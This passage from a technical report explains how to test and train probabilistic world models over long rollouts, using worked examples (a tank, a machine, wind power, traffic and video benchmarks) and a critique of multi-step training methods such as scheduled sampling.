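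3. It draws a next state from a randomly chosen member, as in ordinary trajectory sampling.
4. It treats this draw as a noisy measurement of the state the real system would have reached, and calculates which real states are likely given that measurement.
5. It draws the next state of the rollout from that distribution.

In the drift example, the noise variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 0.09. Infoprop moves the draw from step 3 about 8% of the way back to the combined mean, then adds a little noise with variance 0.083. The result has a variance of exactly 1, the same as if Infoprop had sampled directly from the combined forecast. Treating the draw as a measurement is useful because it lets Infoprop quantify how much information each step loses. The measurement determines the real next state exactly if the members agree perfectly, and less precisely the more they disagree.

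Infoprop measures this loss by the entropy of the distribution in step 4 and uses it to decide when to end a rollout. A rollout ends if the loss at a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of losses for transitions in the real data. It also ends if the total loss so far exceeds 100 times the first percentile, which represents a very accurate step. Both limits apply to each state variable separately, and exceeding any one of them ends the rollout.

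Frauenknecht and colleagues tested this on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Without the stopping rule, Infoprop's rollouts stayed much closer to the real distribution over 20 steps than those from trajectory sampling. With the rule, they remained consistent for up to 100 steps. The method from *When to Trust Your Model*, which uses trajectory sampling, produced very widely scattered predictions when run for 100 steps. This evidence comes from plots of individual state variables, which don't show how accurate the probability of any particular event over the trajectory would be.

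Policies trained on these rollouts did at least as well as those from the group's earlier method on several simulated robots, but training became unstable on a simulated humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute this to the learning algorithm rather than the rollouts, and an experiment on the hopper supports their explanation. In that experiment, the strictest stopping rule they tried gave the best data but an unstable policy, and adding layer normalization to the policy's networks made training stable again. Policy scores are therefore a poor measure of rollout accuracy.

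Infoprop would also be a risky way to estimate the chance of failure. It follows the combined forecast at every step, so in the drift example it gives a 0.1% chance of passing 30, lower than either form of trajectory sampling. Its stopping rule also ends rollouts that enter unfamiliar states, and failures are often unfamiliar. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 rollouts stop early and 80 of the rest fail. The model's failure probability could then be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, depending on how many of the stopped rollouts would have failed.

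### When every member shares the same bias

Infoprop assumes that the ensemble has negligible bias, so that the members' errors cancel when Infoprop combines their predictions. Frauenknecht and colleagues saw no substantial bias in their tests. But disagreement between members is the ensemble's only signal of uncertainty about the model, and an error that all members share produces no disagreement.

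Suppose the real drift is 0.3, but the members' estimates centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Keeping one member per trajectory gives a 0.4% chance of being above 30 after 100 steps, and picking a new one at every step gives 0.1%. The true chance is 50%. Training more members would only locate the centre more precisely, and that centre is wrong. Infoprop's stopping rule wouldn't help either, because it also measures disagreement between members.

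Ensemble members often make the same errors because they share training data, inputs and usually a network design. If a driving dataset contains no icy roads, every member has to extrapolate from dry and wet ones. If every member receives only the latest reading of the warning light, their estimates of the machine's hidden condition will all be wrong in the same way.

The other methods have versions of this problem too. Engineers typically estimate a Gaussian process's length scale from data. If they fix it at too low a value, even exact sampling will represent lasting errors as brief ones. In Huang's approach, the list of candidate terms may omit one that is in the true law. The Gaussian-process correction can partly compensate, but only where there are data to train it.

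Real data can expose a shared bias. Over 100 recorded transitions, the average forecast error has a standard error of 0.1, so a drift of 0.3 would stand out. The bias would also show up in a check of how often real trajectories fall inside the predicted range at each horizon, which the next section describes. Neither check works for states that the recordings never reach, where the members may agree only because they extrapolate in the same way.

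## Testing whole trajectories

A tester can check a 100-step forecast by starting rollouts from a recorded state, running them for 100 steps, and comparing their final states with the state the real system reached by then. This checks one horizon at a time. Stronger checks compare whole paths, or the events along them that matter for a particular use.

### Calibration at each horizon

Suppose the tester runs m rollouts of h steps each from the recorded state at time t. If k of them end below the real value at time t + h, the real value has rank k + 1 among the m + 1 values. When m is large, k/m approximates the PIT at horizon h. Repeating this from many recorded states produces a rank histogram, which should be flat. The tester can also check coverage by counting how often the central 90% of the rollouts contains the real value, which should be 90% of the time.

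The faulty tank model, which pulls the temperature towards its set point by 5% per step instead of 1%, passes this check at one step but fails it soon after.

| Steps ahead | Real temperatures inside the model's 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 50 | 58% |
| 100 | 56% |

A PIT histogram of one-step forecasts could not reveal this fault. At ten steps, 50 separate forecasts would usually be enough to reveal it, because about 38 of the real temperatures would fall inside the interval instead of the 45 expected from a calibrated model.

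In a system with actions, rollouts have to choose their actions with the same policy that controlled the real system. Suppose a pilot steers a drone through gusts, and a tester replays the recorded steering in the model. The pilot was correcting for the real gusts, but each rollout draws different ones, so the simulated drones drift off course even if the model is perfect.

Overlapping windows create a different problem because their outcomes are not independent. A recording of 10,000 steps has 9,900 possible starting points for a 100-step forecast, but forecasts that start at steps 500 and 501 share 99 of their 100 steps. If unusual noise pushes one outcome outside its interval, it usually pushes the other outside too. Treating all 9,900 as independent would give the 90% coverage figure a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. For the tank, the correct standard error is about 2 points,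 only slightly better than the 3 points from 100 non-overlapping windows.

Even a perfect model has correlated PITs at neighbouring starting points when h is greater than one, so the one-step independence test cannot be applied directly. The simplest fix is to space the starting points at least h steps apart.

Horizon-wise calibration can also miss serious errors. The machine model, which gives "degraded" a probability of 10% at every step, passes at every horizon because the real machine is degraded 10% of the time. Grouping the forecasts by starting state reveals the model's error at short horizons, since a normal machine has only a 1% chance of being degraded one step later. After 50 steps that chance is 9.9%, so the grouped test finds almost no error, even though the model is still badly wrong about how long the machine runs without degrading.

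### Shuffled rollouts

A horizon-wise check doesn't test how the states within a rollout depend on each other. To see this, we can take a large set of perfect rollouts of the machine, started at random moments, and at each step randomly reassign the states among the rollouts. Each step still has exactly the same states, so every horizon-wise result is unchanged. But a rollout that was degraded at step 7 is now no more likely than any other to be degraded at step 8. The shuffled set behaves just like the faulty machine model, and its share of rollouts with no degraded step falls from 74% to 12%.

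*Expectations vs. Realities* (2026) applied a similar idea to the metrics themselves, using a noisy version of the Mackey–Glass equation, a standard test system for forecasting. Shuffling the values of a sequence destroyed its structure over time, but the Wasserstein distance between the sets of values did not reflect the change, because it ignores order.

To detect shuffling, a test has to treat the trajectory as one object. The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery proposed in 2007, does this by treating a trajectory of T numbers as a single point in T dimensions. If y is the real trajectory, and X and X′ are two independent rollouts from the same start, the score is

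ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance and lower scores are better. The first term is small if the rollouts are close to what happened. The second gives credit for spread, so a model can't do well just by returning the same central path every time. The energy score is strictly proper, which means that only the true distribution achieves the best expected score. Computing the second term from every pair of rollouts takes time proportional to m², but *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) also uses a cheaper version that pairs each rollout with just one other.

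Strict propriety guarantees that a wrong model has a worse expected score, but the difference may be small. Suppose the two steps of a trajectory are standard normal values with a correlation of 0.9. A model that treats the steps as independent has an expected energy score of 0.863, only 4% worse than the correct model's 0.827. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes that Scheuerer and Hamill found the same insensitivity in higher-dimensional normal distributions.

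Scheuerer and Hamill responded with the variogram score, in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015). It compares the differences between steps:

VS = the sum over all pairs of steps i, j of ( |y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p )².

In the two-step example with p = 0.5, the independent model's expected variogram score is more than four times as high as the correct model's. The two real values typically differ by about 0.36 and the independent model's by about 1.13, and the score measures this mismatch directly.

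However, a score that uses only differences also misses some errors. Adding 50 degrees to every step of every rollout leaves the variogram score unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of every value. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) explains that the score is not strictly proper because it depends on just one average for each difference, and recommends using several scores together. A 1,000-step trajectory has almost half a million pairs of steps, so testers may want to weight the pairs that matter for the intended use more heavily.

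### Ranking whole trajectories

A tester can also build a rank histogram for whole trajectories, using a rule that orders them. The tester pools the real trajectory with the m rollouts, scores all m + 1 trajectories with that rule, and records the rank of the real one. If the real trajectory comes from the same distribution as the rollouts, every rank is equally likely. This is true for any rule that treats all the trajectories alike, but the rule determines which errors the test can find.

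One rule counts how many of the other trajectories lie below a given trajectory at every step. It works in a few dimensions but fails over long horizons. If the steps are independent, the chance that one trajectory lies below another at all 20 steps is about one in a million, so almost every trajectory gets a count of zero and random tie-breaking determines the ranks.

Another rule uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that connects a group of points. The tester removes each trajectory in turn and measures the length of the tree that connects the rest. Removing an outlier leaves an unusually short tree, so a real trajectory that is unlike the rollouts tends to get an extreme rank. *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008) compares the histogram of these ranks with a more direct multivariate version of the ordinary rank histogram.

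### Wind-power scenarios

Grid operators need forecasts of how wind power will vary over the next few days, because storage and backup plants depend on the sequence of high and low output. In *Evaluating the quality of scenarios of short-term wind power generation*, Pinson and Girard (2012) criticise the usual practice of checking each forecast hour separately. Their examples in *Diagnostic approaches for scenarios of short-term wind power generation* (Girard and Pinson, 2014) are close to a real-world version of the shuffling test.

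The study compared three sets of 51 trajectories, covering up to 72 hours. One set came from an ensemble of weather forecasts. The other two came from a Gaussian copula, which draws correlated normal values and converts each one into the matching quantile of that hour's wind-power forecast. The correlation between two times falls off as exp(−distance/ν). One copula set used ν = 7, which gives neighbouring times a correlation of 0.87. The other used ν = 1, which lowers that correlation to 0.37 and makes the trajectories jagged. All three sets have the same forecast distribution at each hour.

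A minimum-spanning-tree histogram easily ruled out the jagged set. One of its 52 bars contained 24% of the cases, when a flat histogram would have about 2% in each. But Girard and Pinson found it difficult to choose between the other two sets. The energy scores were as follows, with lower being better:

| What the score compares | Copula, ν = 1 | Copula, ν = 7 | Weather ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
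| Power, ordinary distance | 1.164 | 1.149 | 1.130 |
| Changes between neighbouring times, ordinary distance | 0.771 | 0.613 | 0.603 |
| Changes between neighbouring times, largest difference only | 0.738 | 0.486 | 0.452 |

The standard energy score barely separates the jagged set from the smoother copula, since their scores differ by 0.015, about one standard error. When the same score is applied to changes in power, the jagged set scores about 26% worse. Using only the largest difference also separates the weather ensemble from the smoother copula, with a gap of 0.034 and standard errors of about 0.004.

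Girard and Pinson then asked whether power would vary by more than a given amount within a given window, such as half of total capacity within 12 hours. For that event, the two better sets distinguished high-risk situations from low-risk ones equally well, but their probabilities were not equally reliable.

### Events and summary quantities

An event or a summary number is often the most useful way to compare trajectories. Common choices include:

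- the first-passage time, which is the first step at which the system enters a given region;
- the maximum value along the trajectory;
- the number of steps spent in a region.

The tester calculates the chosen number for the real trajectory and for every rollout from the same start, then ranks the real trajectory's value among them. This is a whole-trajectory rank histogram whose ordering rule has a practical meaning. If some trajectories don't enter the region before the horizon, the tester can give them all a first-passage time of T + 1 and break ties at random.

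The machine model fails this test badly. Starting from normal, the real machine takes 100 steps on average to degrade, but the model takes 10. The two distributions would therefore differ greatly over a horizon long enough to include many of the real breakdowns.

For a yes-or-no event, the forecast probability is the share of rollouts in which the event occurs. If 30 of 1,000 rollouts from the same start end in a collision, the model's collision probability for that start is 3%. The tester groups starts with similar forecast probabilities and compares the probabilities in each group with how often the event actually occurred. This applies Dawid's test for daily weather forecasts to whole trajectories.

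This test has the same weakness, because a forecast can pass it while ignoring the machine's current state. A forecaster who always gives the machine a 74% chance of running for the next 20 steps without degrading is perfectly calibrated for that event, even though the true chance is 82% if the machine is normal now and 7% if it is degraded. The tester therefore also needs a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 otherwise). Always saying 74% gives an expected Brier score of 0.191, which is worse than the 0.141 for the state-dependent probabilities.

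Testing a model's probability for one event provides little information about its probabilities for other events. A model could give the right probability of a collision within 1,000 steps but predict that most collisions happen in the first 100, when they are actually spread over the whole run. This error wouldn't matter for estimating the total number of crashes, but it would matter for deciding when a safety driver should be most alert. As a compromise, *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) describes energy and variogram scores that cover the whole trajectory but give more weight to extreme outcomes.

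### Two-sample tests and classifiers

A tester who doesn't know which event to choose can use a two-sample test to look for any difference between a set of real trajectories and a set of rollouts. The test calculates a distance between the two sets, shuffles the "real" and "simulated" labels at random, and calculates the distance again. After 1,000 relabelings, the tester can see whether the original distance is larger than chance would explain.

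The energy score leads to one such measure. The amount by which a model's expected score exceeds the best possible one is

E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖,

where X and X′ are rollouts and Y and Y′ are real trajectories. This is zero only if the two distributions are the same. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) explains that the energy and variogram scores both belong to a family called kernel scores. Another member corresponds to the maximum mean discrepancy, a popular distance for two-sample tests. The distance inherits the weaknesses of the score it comes from, so an energy-based test can need many trajectories to detect incorrect dependence over time.

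Another option is to train a classifier to tell real trajectories from simulated ones and test it on trajectories it hasn't seen. If its accuracy is a on equal numbers of each, then by the guessing formula given earlier, the total variation distance is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. For the machine, guessing "real" whenever a 20-step trajectory has no degraded step is right 81% of the time, which implies a distance of at least 0.62, the same figure as before. A classifier that looked at one state at a time would do no better than chance.

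The classifier should also receive the starting state. Otherwise, a model that ignored its input and returned realistic trajectories from randomly chosen starts would pass, although its forecasts would be useless.

Both high and low classifier accuracy can be misleading. A classifier may recognise simulated video from a faint texture that has no effect on whether a robot drops a cup. Accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier is too weak or has too little data. If the world model is wrong about a failure that occurs in one trajectory in 1,000, and right about everything else, even the best classifier's accuracy is only about 50.05%. Estimating accuracy with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points takes a million test cases.

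### CaliBench: known odds in generated video

Most real systems provide only one outcome from each starting state, so *CaliBench* uses situations in which the correct odds are known. Odyssey, a company that sells world models, released the benchmark in August 2026 and used it to test six video models from other developers: Veo 3.1 from Google, Cosmos3-Super from Nvidia, Gen-4.5 from Runway, SeeDance-2.0 from ByteDance, and HappyHorse-1.0 and WAN-2.7 from Alibaba.

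Each model received a starting image and a text prompt for each of nine scenes and generated 32 videos per scene, for a total of 1,728 videos across all models. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified the outcome of each video three times, and the majority answer was used. Its answers matched a human's on 152 of 162 videos.

Even a perfect model's results would rarely have a total variation distance of zero from the correct odds. In 32 fair coin flips, the number of heads differs from 16 by 2.2 on average, a distance of about 0.07. The distance expected by chance is larger when there are more possible outcomes. The table shows this expected distance for 32 readable videos, alongside the range of results for models that produced more than three readable videos.

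| Scene | Correct odds | Distance expected by chance | Measured distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball at a fork; person at a T-junction | 1/2 each | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.50 |
| Roulette colour | 18/37 red, 18/37 black, 1/37 green | 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| Suit of a drawn card | 1/4 each | 0.12 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Die | 1/6 each | 0.16 | 0.28 to 0.83 |
| Galton boards, one drawn and one photographic | Binomial, 11 bins | 0.18 | 0.20 to 0.75 |
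| Lottery ball | 1/20 each | 0.32 | 0.40 to 0.95 |

A Galton board drops a ball through rows of pegs, each of which sends it left or right. The ninth scene was a double pendulum, which should be equally likely to finish on either side. No model produced more than three readable videos of it.

The most common fault was that models produced a few outcomes too often. The die landed on the same number in all 32 of Veo 3.1's videos, and with most models the ball on the Galton boards fell into the central bin far more often than the correct 24.6%. Of the 44 combinations of scene and model with enough readable videos to test, 28 were significantly miscalibrated after a correction for multiple tests, and no model was best in every scene.

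The remaining 16 combinations are weak evidence of good calibration. With 32 readable videos, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a distance of 0.24 at the fork, so about one time in five it would miss a model that sends the ball left 74% of the time. For the Galton boards, the distance has to reach 0.49 before the test has an 80% chance of detecting it.

Unreadable videos are another difficulty, because the distance is calculated only from readable ones. On the die, Odyssey varied the guidance scale of Cosmos3-Super, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the video. At the highest setting, every video was readable and the distance was 0.51. At the lowest, the distance fell to 0.17, no more than chance would produce, but a third of the videos were unreadable. In *Introducing CaliBench*, Sadeghi (2026) warns that a simulator that collapses onto the most likely outcome would miss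 the rare dangerous events that engineers run simulations to find.

*CaliBench* scores only final outcomes, so a model could pass with the right share of left turns and still give the wrong probability for two left turns in a row.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

For traffic, nobody knows the correct odds, and each recorded scene has only one real future. In 2023, Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, created a public traffic simulation challenge. Each model receives about one second of recorded movement and a map, and must simulate the next eight seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. It produces 32 possible futures for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The test set contains 44,920 scenes.

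The simulated road users have to react to one another and to the self-driving car. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) explains why replaying recorded traffic isn't enough. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the car behind it continues on its recorded path and may hit it. Replay therefore makes real drivers appear much more aggressive than they are.

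The original scoring method had four steps:

1. It calculated nine quantities from the movements, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and driving off the road.
2. It built a histogram of each quantity from the 32 simulated futures.
3. It found the probability that the histogram gave to the recorded value at each step, and took the geometric mean over the steps.
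4. It combined the nine results in a weighted average, with double weight for collisions and for leaving the road.

The final score lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. Montali and colleagues treated time steps as independent so that a model wouldn't have to reproduce a manoeuvre at exactly the right moment. As a result, even 32 copies of the real future scored 0.722, which they treat as a practical upper limit.

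This choice also means that the score does not check whether a driver who is cautious after two seconds is still cautious after seven. Randomly shuffled positions would still score badly, because speed and acceleration depend on how positions change between neighbouring steps. According to Waymo's *Scenario Generation* page, the challenge scores each road user separately, while a related challenge scores the distribution over all of them together.

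In 2023, a model that kept every road user at a constant velocity scored 0.287, and the best submission scored 0.645. Results from that year also show that running a model on its own outputs more often can lower its score. Wayformer, which predicts several seconds of movement at once, scored 0.575 when it made a new prediction every half second, but 0.338 when it made one every tenth of a second and so used its own output as input five times as often. The winning team was the only one to train its model on the model's own simulated outputs, an approach the next section covers.

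Scores from later years are not directly comparable because the metrics have changed. The 2025 version, described on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, adds a check for running red lights. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports scores under this version of 0.399 for constant velocity and 0.715 for its own model. It attributes most of the remaining gap between its model and the leading ones to collisions and driving off the road, where errors accumulate over the eight seconds. Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, a third-party list of results, puts SMART-R1 first with 0.786 and the next two entries within 0.001 of it. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open.

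A high score is becoming harder to interpret as teams start to train on the metric. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the challenge's score as the reward in reinforcement learning and reports state-of-the-art results. This should improve whatever the score measures, but it doesn't reward the model for getting anything else right.

The challenge's eight-second simulations leave out road users who arrive after the start, but a simulation of several minutes has to include them. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) found that scenes with no new arrivals got the highest scores on the usual likelihood measure, so it instead compared the real and simulated distributions of arrivals directly.

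### What a finite test can rule out

A finite set of real trajectories can rule out large errors in the probabilities of common events. If an event occurs in 30 of 100 independent trajectories, its true probability is probably between about 21% and 40%. That is enough to reject a model that predicts 60%, but not one that predicts 25%. Rare events are much harder. An event with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 trajectories at all, so the data may not distinguish it from an event a hundred times rarer. (A later section covers how many failure-free runs a safety claim requires.)

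No finite test can show that two distributions over continuous trajectories are close in total variation distance. For example, a simulator could store a billion trajectories from the real system and pick one at random each time. Its total variation distance from the real system would be 1, the largest possible, because the real system has essentially no chance of exactly repeating any stored trajectory. But a tester who drew 1,000 trajectories from the simulator would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing a repeat, and without a repeat could not tell the simulator from the real system.

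That simulator would also be excellent for almost any practical purpose, so it makes sense to test the events that matter instead of looking for any difference. The choice of test can reverse a ranking. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the best Waymo score, 0.755. Models that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves scored at most 0.725, but they collided less often and completed more of their tasks.

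*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites a hypothetical model that matches human driving in every way except that it never collides or leaves the road. This model would score 0.72, while one that also reproduces the recorded rate of these events would score 0.82, even though some of the recorded events are probably labelling errors. An engineer generating clean driving examples might prefer the first model, but it is useless for estimating how often a self-driving car will be hit, because its estimate would always be zero.

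The challenge also scores only selected road users in each scene. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds a second test that counts collisions and traffic violations among all moving road users, which matters if the self-driving car may meet any of them.

Testers should choose the event, the horizon and the acceptable error before they see the results. Girard and Pinson warn that one can often find a metric that favours a given method. Running many checks also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a perfect model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. For the tank, an engineer who needs the temperature to stay within 15 degrees for 1,000 steps should compare when the real and simulated temperatures first cross that limit. Each comparison takes up to 1,000 steps of real operation, so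 a recording of 10,000 steps provides only about ten.

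## Training models for many steps

Most world models learn from single steps through teacher forcing, which is simple and uses every recorded transition as a training example. Single-step training with log loss also has the right target, because the excess loss at each step adds up exactly to the divergence between the real trajectory distribution P and the modeled distribution Q. A model that reached the lowest possible loss would have Q equal to P.

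Trained models are imperfect because they learn from limited data, and some also lack the memory they would need to represent the real system. Video models' rollouts also stop resembling the recordings within seconds, and training on real histories doesn't control what happens after that. Researchers have therefore tried training on many steps at once, but several of their methods give the best training score to a model with the wrong trajectory distribution.

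### Adding up the errors over a rollout

The simplest way to train a one-step model for many steps is to run it for H steps from a recorded state and minimize the sum of squared errors between the predicted and recorded states. The model still predicts one step at a time, but training now fits it to the whole run.

Squared error is a poor choice for a stochastic model. Let X be the simulated state after h steps and y the real one, both from the same start. Their random parts are independent, so

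E(X − y)² = (difference between their means)² + Var(X) + Var(y).

Training cannot change Var(y), but it can lower the loss by shrinking Var(X). The loss is lowest when the model has no spread and always returns the mean.

The tank shows what happens if training can shrink the spread only partly. The real temperature follows x′ = 0.99x plus noise with variance 1. Suppose an engineer fixes the model's noise at the correct variance and trains only the coefficient, using the squared error of sampled temperatures 50 steps ahead. Excluding Var(y), the expected loss is 31.9 for the correct coefficient of 0.99 and 23.6 for a coefficient of 0.97, which is close to the minimum. The smaller coefficient pulls the temperature more strongly towards the set point, which makes the average forecast worse but reduces the spread enough to lower the total loss.

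The trained model has a long-run standard deviation of 4.1 degrees instead of 7.1. It predicts that the tank will be more than 15 degrees from its set point 0.03% of the time, but the true figure is 3.4%. Multi-step training created the same kind of fault here as in the tank model with a coefficient of 0.95.

The engineer could run the model's mean forward instead of sampling. This would recover the coefficient of 0.99, but the loss would contain no information about the spread. A proper scoring rule such as the energy score avoids both problems.

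Long rollouts also make training harder. To calculate how a parameter affects the error at step 50, the training algorithm multiplies the model's slopes at every step in between. If each slope is 1.1, the product over 50 steps is 117, and if each is 0.9, the product is 0.005. The adjustments to the parameter can therefore be far too large or almost zero. Song and colleagues describe this problem for policies that learn by passing gradients through a model's rollouts, and add that the computer has to store every intermediate step.

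### Practice on the model's own outputs

Another approach is to use the model's own predictions as training inputs, so that it learns to handle imperfect ones. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell proposed one such method, Data as Demonstrator, in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (2015). It runs the model alongside a recording and pairs each predicted state with the recorded state one step later. For example, if the recording goes 10, 11, 12 and the model predicts 10.5 instead of 11, the new training example has 10.5 as its input and 12 as its target, so the model learns to return to the recorded path. This approach has improved multi-step predictions in practice, according to Somalwar, Lee and colleagues in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026).

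The method makes sense for a model that returns a single predicted state, but with sampled rollouts it can make a correct model wrong. Suppose a perfect model of the tank starts from a recorded temperature. Ten steps later, the simulated and recorded temperatures differ only because each has received its own noise. If we fit a coefficient to predict the next recorded temperature from the simulated one at that point, the best fit is 0.81 instead of 0.99. At 50 steps into the rollout, it is 0.36.

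Scheduled sampling has the same weakness. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for models that generate sequences such as sentences. At each position, the model randomly receives either the real previous token or one that it sampled itself, but the target is always the real next token. The share of sampled inputs rises during training, so the inputs gradually become more like those in a rollout.

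Huszár showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) that this procedure can favor a wrong joint distribution, even with unlimited data. Two binary variables are enough to demonstrate this. The model has to learn the weather on two consecutive days in the two-state climate, where a randomly chosen day is wet with probability 25%, and rain follows a wet day with probability 70% and a dry day with probability 10%.

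If both recorded days are wet but the model samples a dry first day, scheduled sampling trains the model to predict rain after a dry day. The sampled first day is independent of the recorded second day, so when every input is sampled, the best forecast for day two is a 25% chance of rain whatever the input. The forecaster at the start of this report gives that same forecast every morning.

If half of the inputs are sampled, the best forecast is the average of the correct probability and 25%. That gives 47.5% after a wet day and 17.5% after a dry one. (The calculation assumes that training doesn't adjust the first day's samples to make the second day easier to predict.)

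| Weather on two consecutive days | Real | Half of inputs sampled | All inputs sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wet | 17.5% | 11.9% | 6.3% |
| One wet, one dry | 15.0% | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| Both dry | 67.5% | 61.9% | 56.3% |

When all inputs are sampled, the correct model has an expected log loss of 0.74 nats on the second day, while a model that always predicts 25% has a loss of 0.56. With real inputs, the correct model's loss drops to 0.40 and the other model's stays at 0.56. Scheduled sampling is therefore not a proper scoring rule.

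The damage depends on how much of the future is random. If the starting state and the actions almost determine what happens next, the sampled and recorded histories will be nearly the same, and training on the model's own outputs mostly teaches it to correct real mistakes. If the histories differ by chance, the same training makes each predicted step depend less on the one before.

### Self Forcing and its successors

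Current video models use the same idea on a larger scale, because visual errors compound and can turn a bowl on a table into a blob within seconds.

*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates video during training as it would in use, producing each new part from the model's own earlier frames. It then compares the distribution of generated videos with a target distribution. This avoids Huszár's objection in principle, because the loss doesn't pair a generated history with the next frame of some other future. However, the target usually comes from a teacher, a second, often larger model that processes all the frames of a video together. If the teacher gives a dropped cup the wrong probability, a model that matches the teacher perfectly will reproduce the error.

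Some successors again compare each rollout with a recording. In *MWM*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what a mobile robot will see as it moves. After ordinary training, they ran the model on its own frames and scored each frame against the recording using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. They updated only a small set of layers to preserve the visual detail the model had already learned.

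They compared the result with an earlier navigation model, NWM, on recordings from a university campus. Both are diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in a series of passes. More passes usually give a better image but take longer.

| Model | LPIPS after 1 second | LPIPS after 16 seconds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NWM, 5 passes | 0.581 | 0.734 | 0.153 |
| NWM, 25 passes | 0.478 | 0.569 | 0.091 |
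| MWM, 5 passes | 0.368 | 0.495 | 0.127 |

MWM was the most accurate at every horizon. But it already had most of its advantage after one second, and its error then grew faster than that of NWM with 25 passes. The table is good evidence that MWM predicts better, but weaker evidence that the training slowed the accumulation of error.

### Reinforcement learning on rollouts

*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve Ctrl-World, an existing model of a robot arm. Given recent images and the robot's planned movements, Ctrl-World generates five frames at a time for three cameras.

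Each training step begins with a real observation. The model generates between zero and nine clips from it, feeding each one back in as input, and then generates 16 different continuations from that point. A reward based on three measures of image similarity ranks the continuations by how closely they match the recording. The update moves the model towards the better continuations and away from the worse ones. Varying the number of clips generated before the continuations exposes the model to both slightly and badly degraded inputs.

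Bardhan and colleagues trained the model for two days on eight Nvidia H200 processors and tested it on rollouts of about 11 seconds. LPIPS fell from 0.081 to 0.070 for the external cameras and from 0.310 to 0.277 for the camera on the robot's wrist. The new model was closer to the recording than the original model was in about 98% of paired comparisons, and human raters preferred its videos in 174 of 217 choices. Its accuracy still declined as the rollouts got longer, but more slowly than the original model's.

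Bardhan and colleagues also trained a version without reinforcement learning, using its own histories as input and the recorded frames as direct targets, a method similar to Data as Demonstrator. The version with reinforcement learning did slightly better on most measures. On the wrist camera, it scored 0.721 on structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.710 for the simpler version, and the two had the same LPIPS. Scoring three clips after the branch instead of one made the results worse, which Bardhan and colleagues attribute to extra noise in the training signal.

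They also checked whether the model could predict how well robot policies would perform. For three policies on three tasks, they compared progress in five real attempts with progress in 11 simulated ones. The correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.80 for the original model, a very small difference given only nine pairs of results. The new model did rank the policies more accurately. Both models tended to make the tasks look easier than they were, which would lead to underestimating failure rates.

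The reward could make this worse, because it compares each continuation with the single recorded future. Suppose a cup slips from the gripper in 10% of real attempts, and the model starts with exactly that probability. A continuation with a slip will match the recording 10% of the time, and one without a slip will match 90% of the time. If training reweighted the continuations by how often they match, the probability of a slip would fall from 10% to 1.2% after one round (0.01 out of 0.82), and further rounds would bring it close to zero.

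The image-similarity scores wouldn't reveal this loss, since a model that never drops the cup matches more recordings than a correct one. Bardhan and colleagues note that their method works with any reward, so the reward could also favour continuations that differ from the other 15. If it balanced this difference correctly against similarity to the recording, as the energy score does, the model would again earn the highest average reward by giving a slip a 10% probability.

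### A separate prediction for each horizon

A model that never receives its own output cannot compound its errors in the usual way. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed training H functions, one for each horizon. The function for step h takes the real starting state and the first h actions, and predicts the state that follows. During a rollout, the policy chooses the next action from the latest predicted state, but the next prediction is still made from the real starting state.

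For systems without randomness, they derived limits on the error in a policy's total reward over H steps. With a one-step model, an error at step h counts H − h times, because it affects all the rewards that follow. With a separate function for each number of steps ahead, each error counts only once. If H is 8 and every prediction has the same error, the limit falls from 28 units to 7. In practice, predicting eight steps ahead is harder than predicting one, so the method only helps if the error of the separate functions grows slowly with the horizon.

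Asadi and colleagues tested it on three simple control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, with horizons of up to eight steps. Policies trained with the separate functions did as well as or better than those trained with a one-step model, averaged over 100 runs. The total running time was always less than double that of the one-step model.

A single network can predict the state at many horizons if it takes the horizon as an extra input. Training a separate function for each horizon would be impractical for a thousand steps. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) uses the single-network design for physical simulations, and its network predicts the state at any chosen time in one pass.

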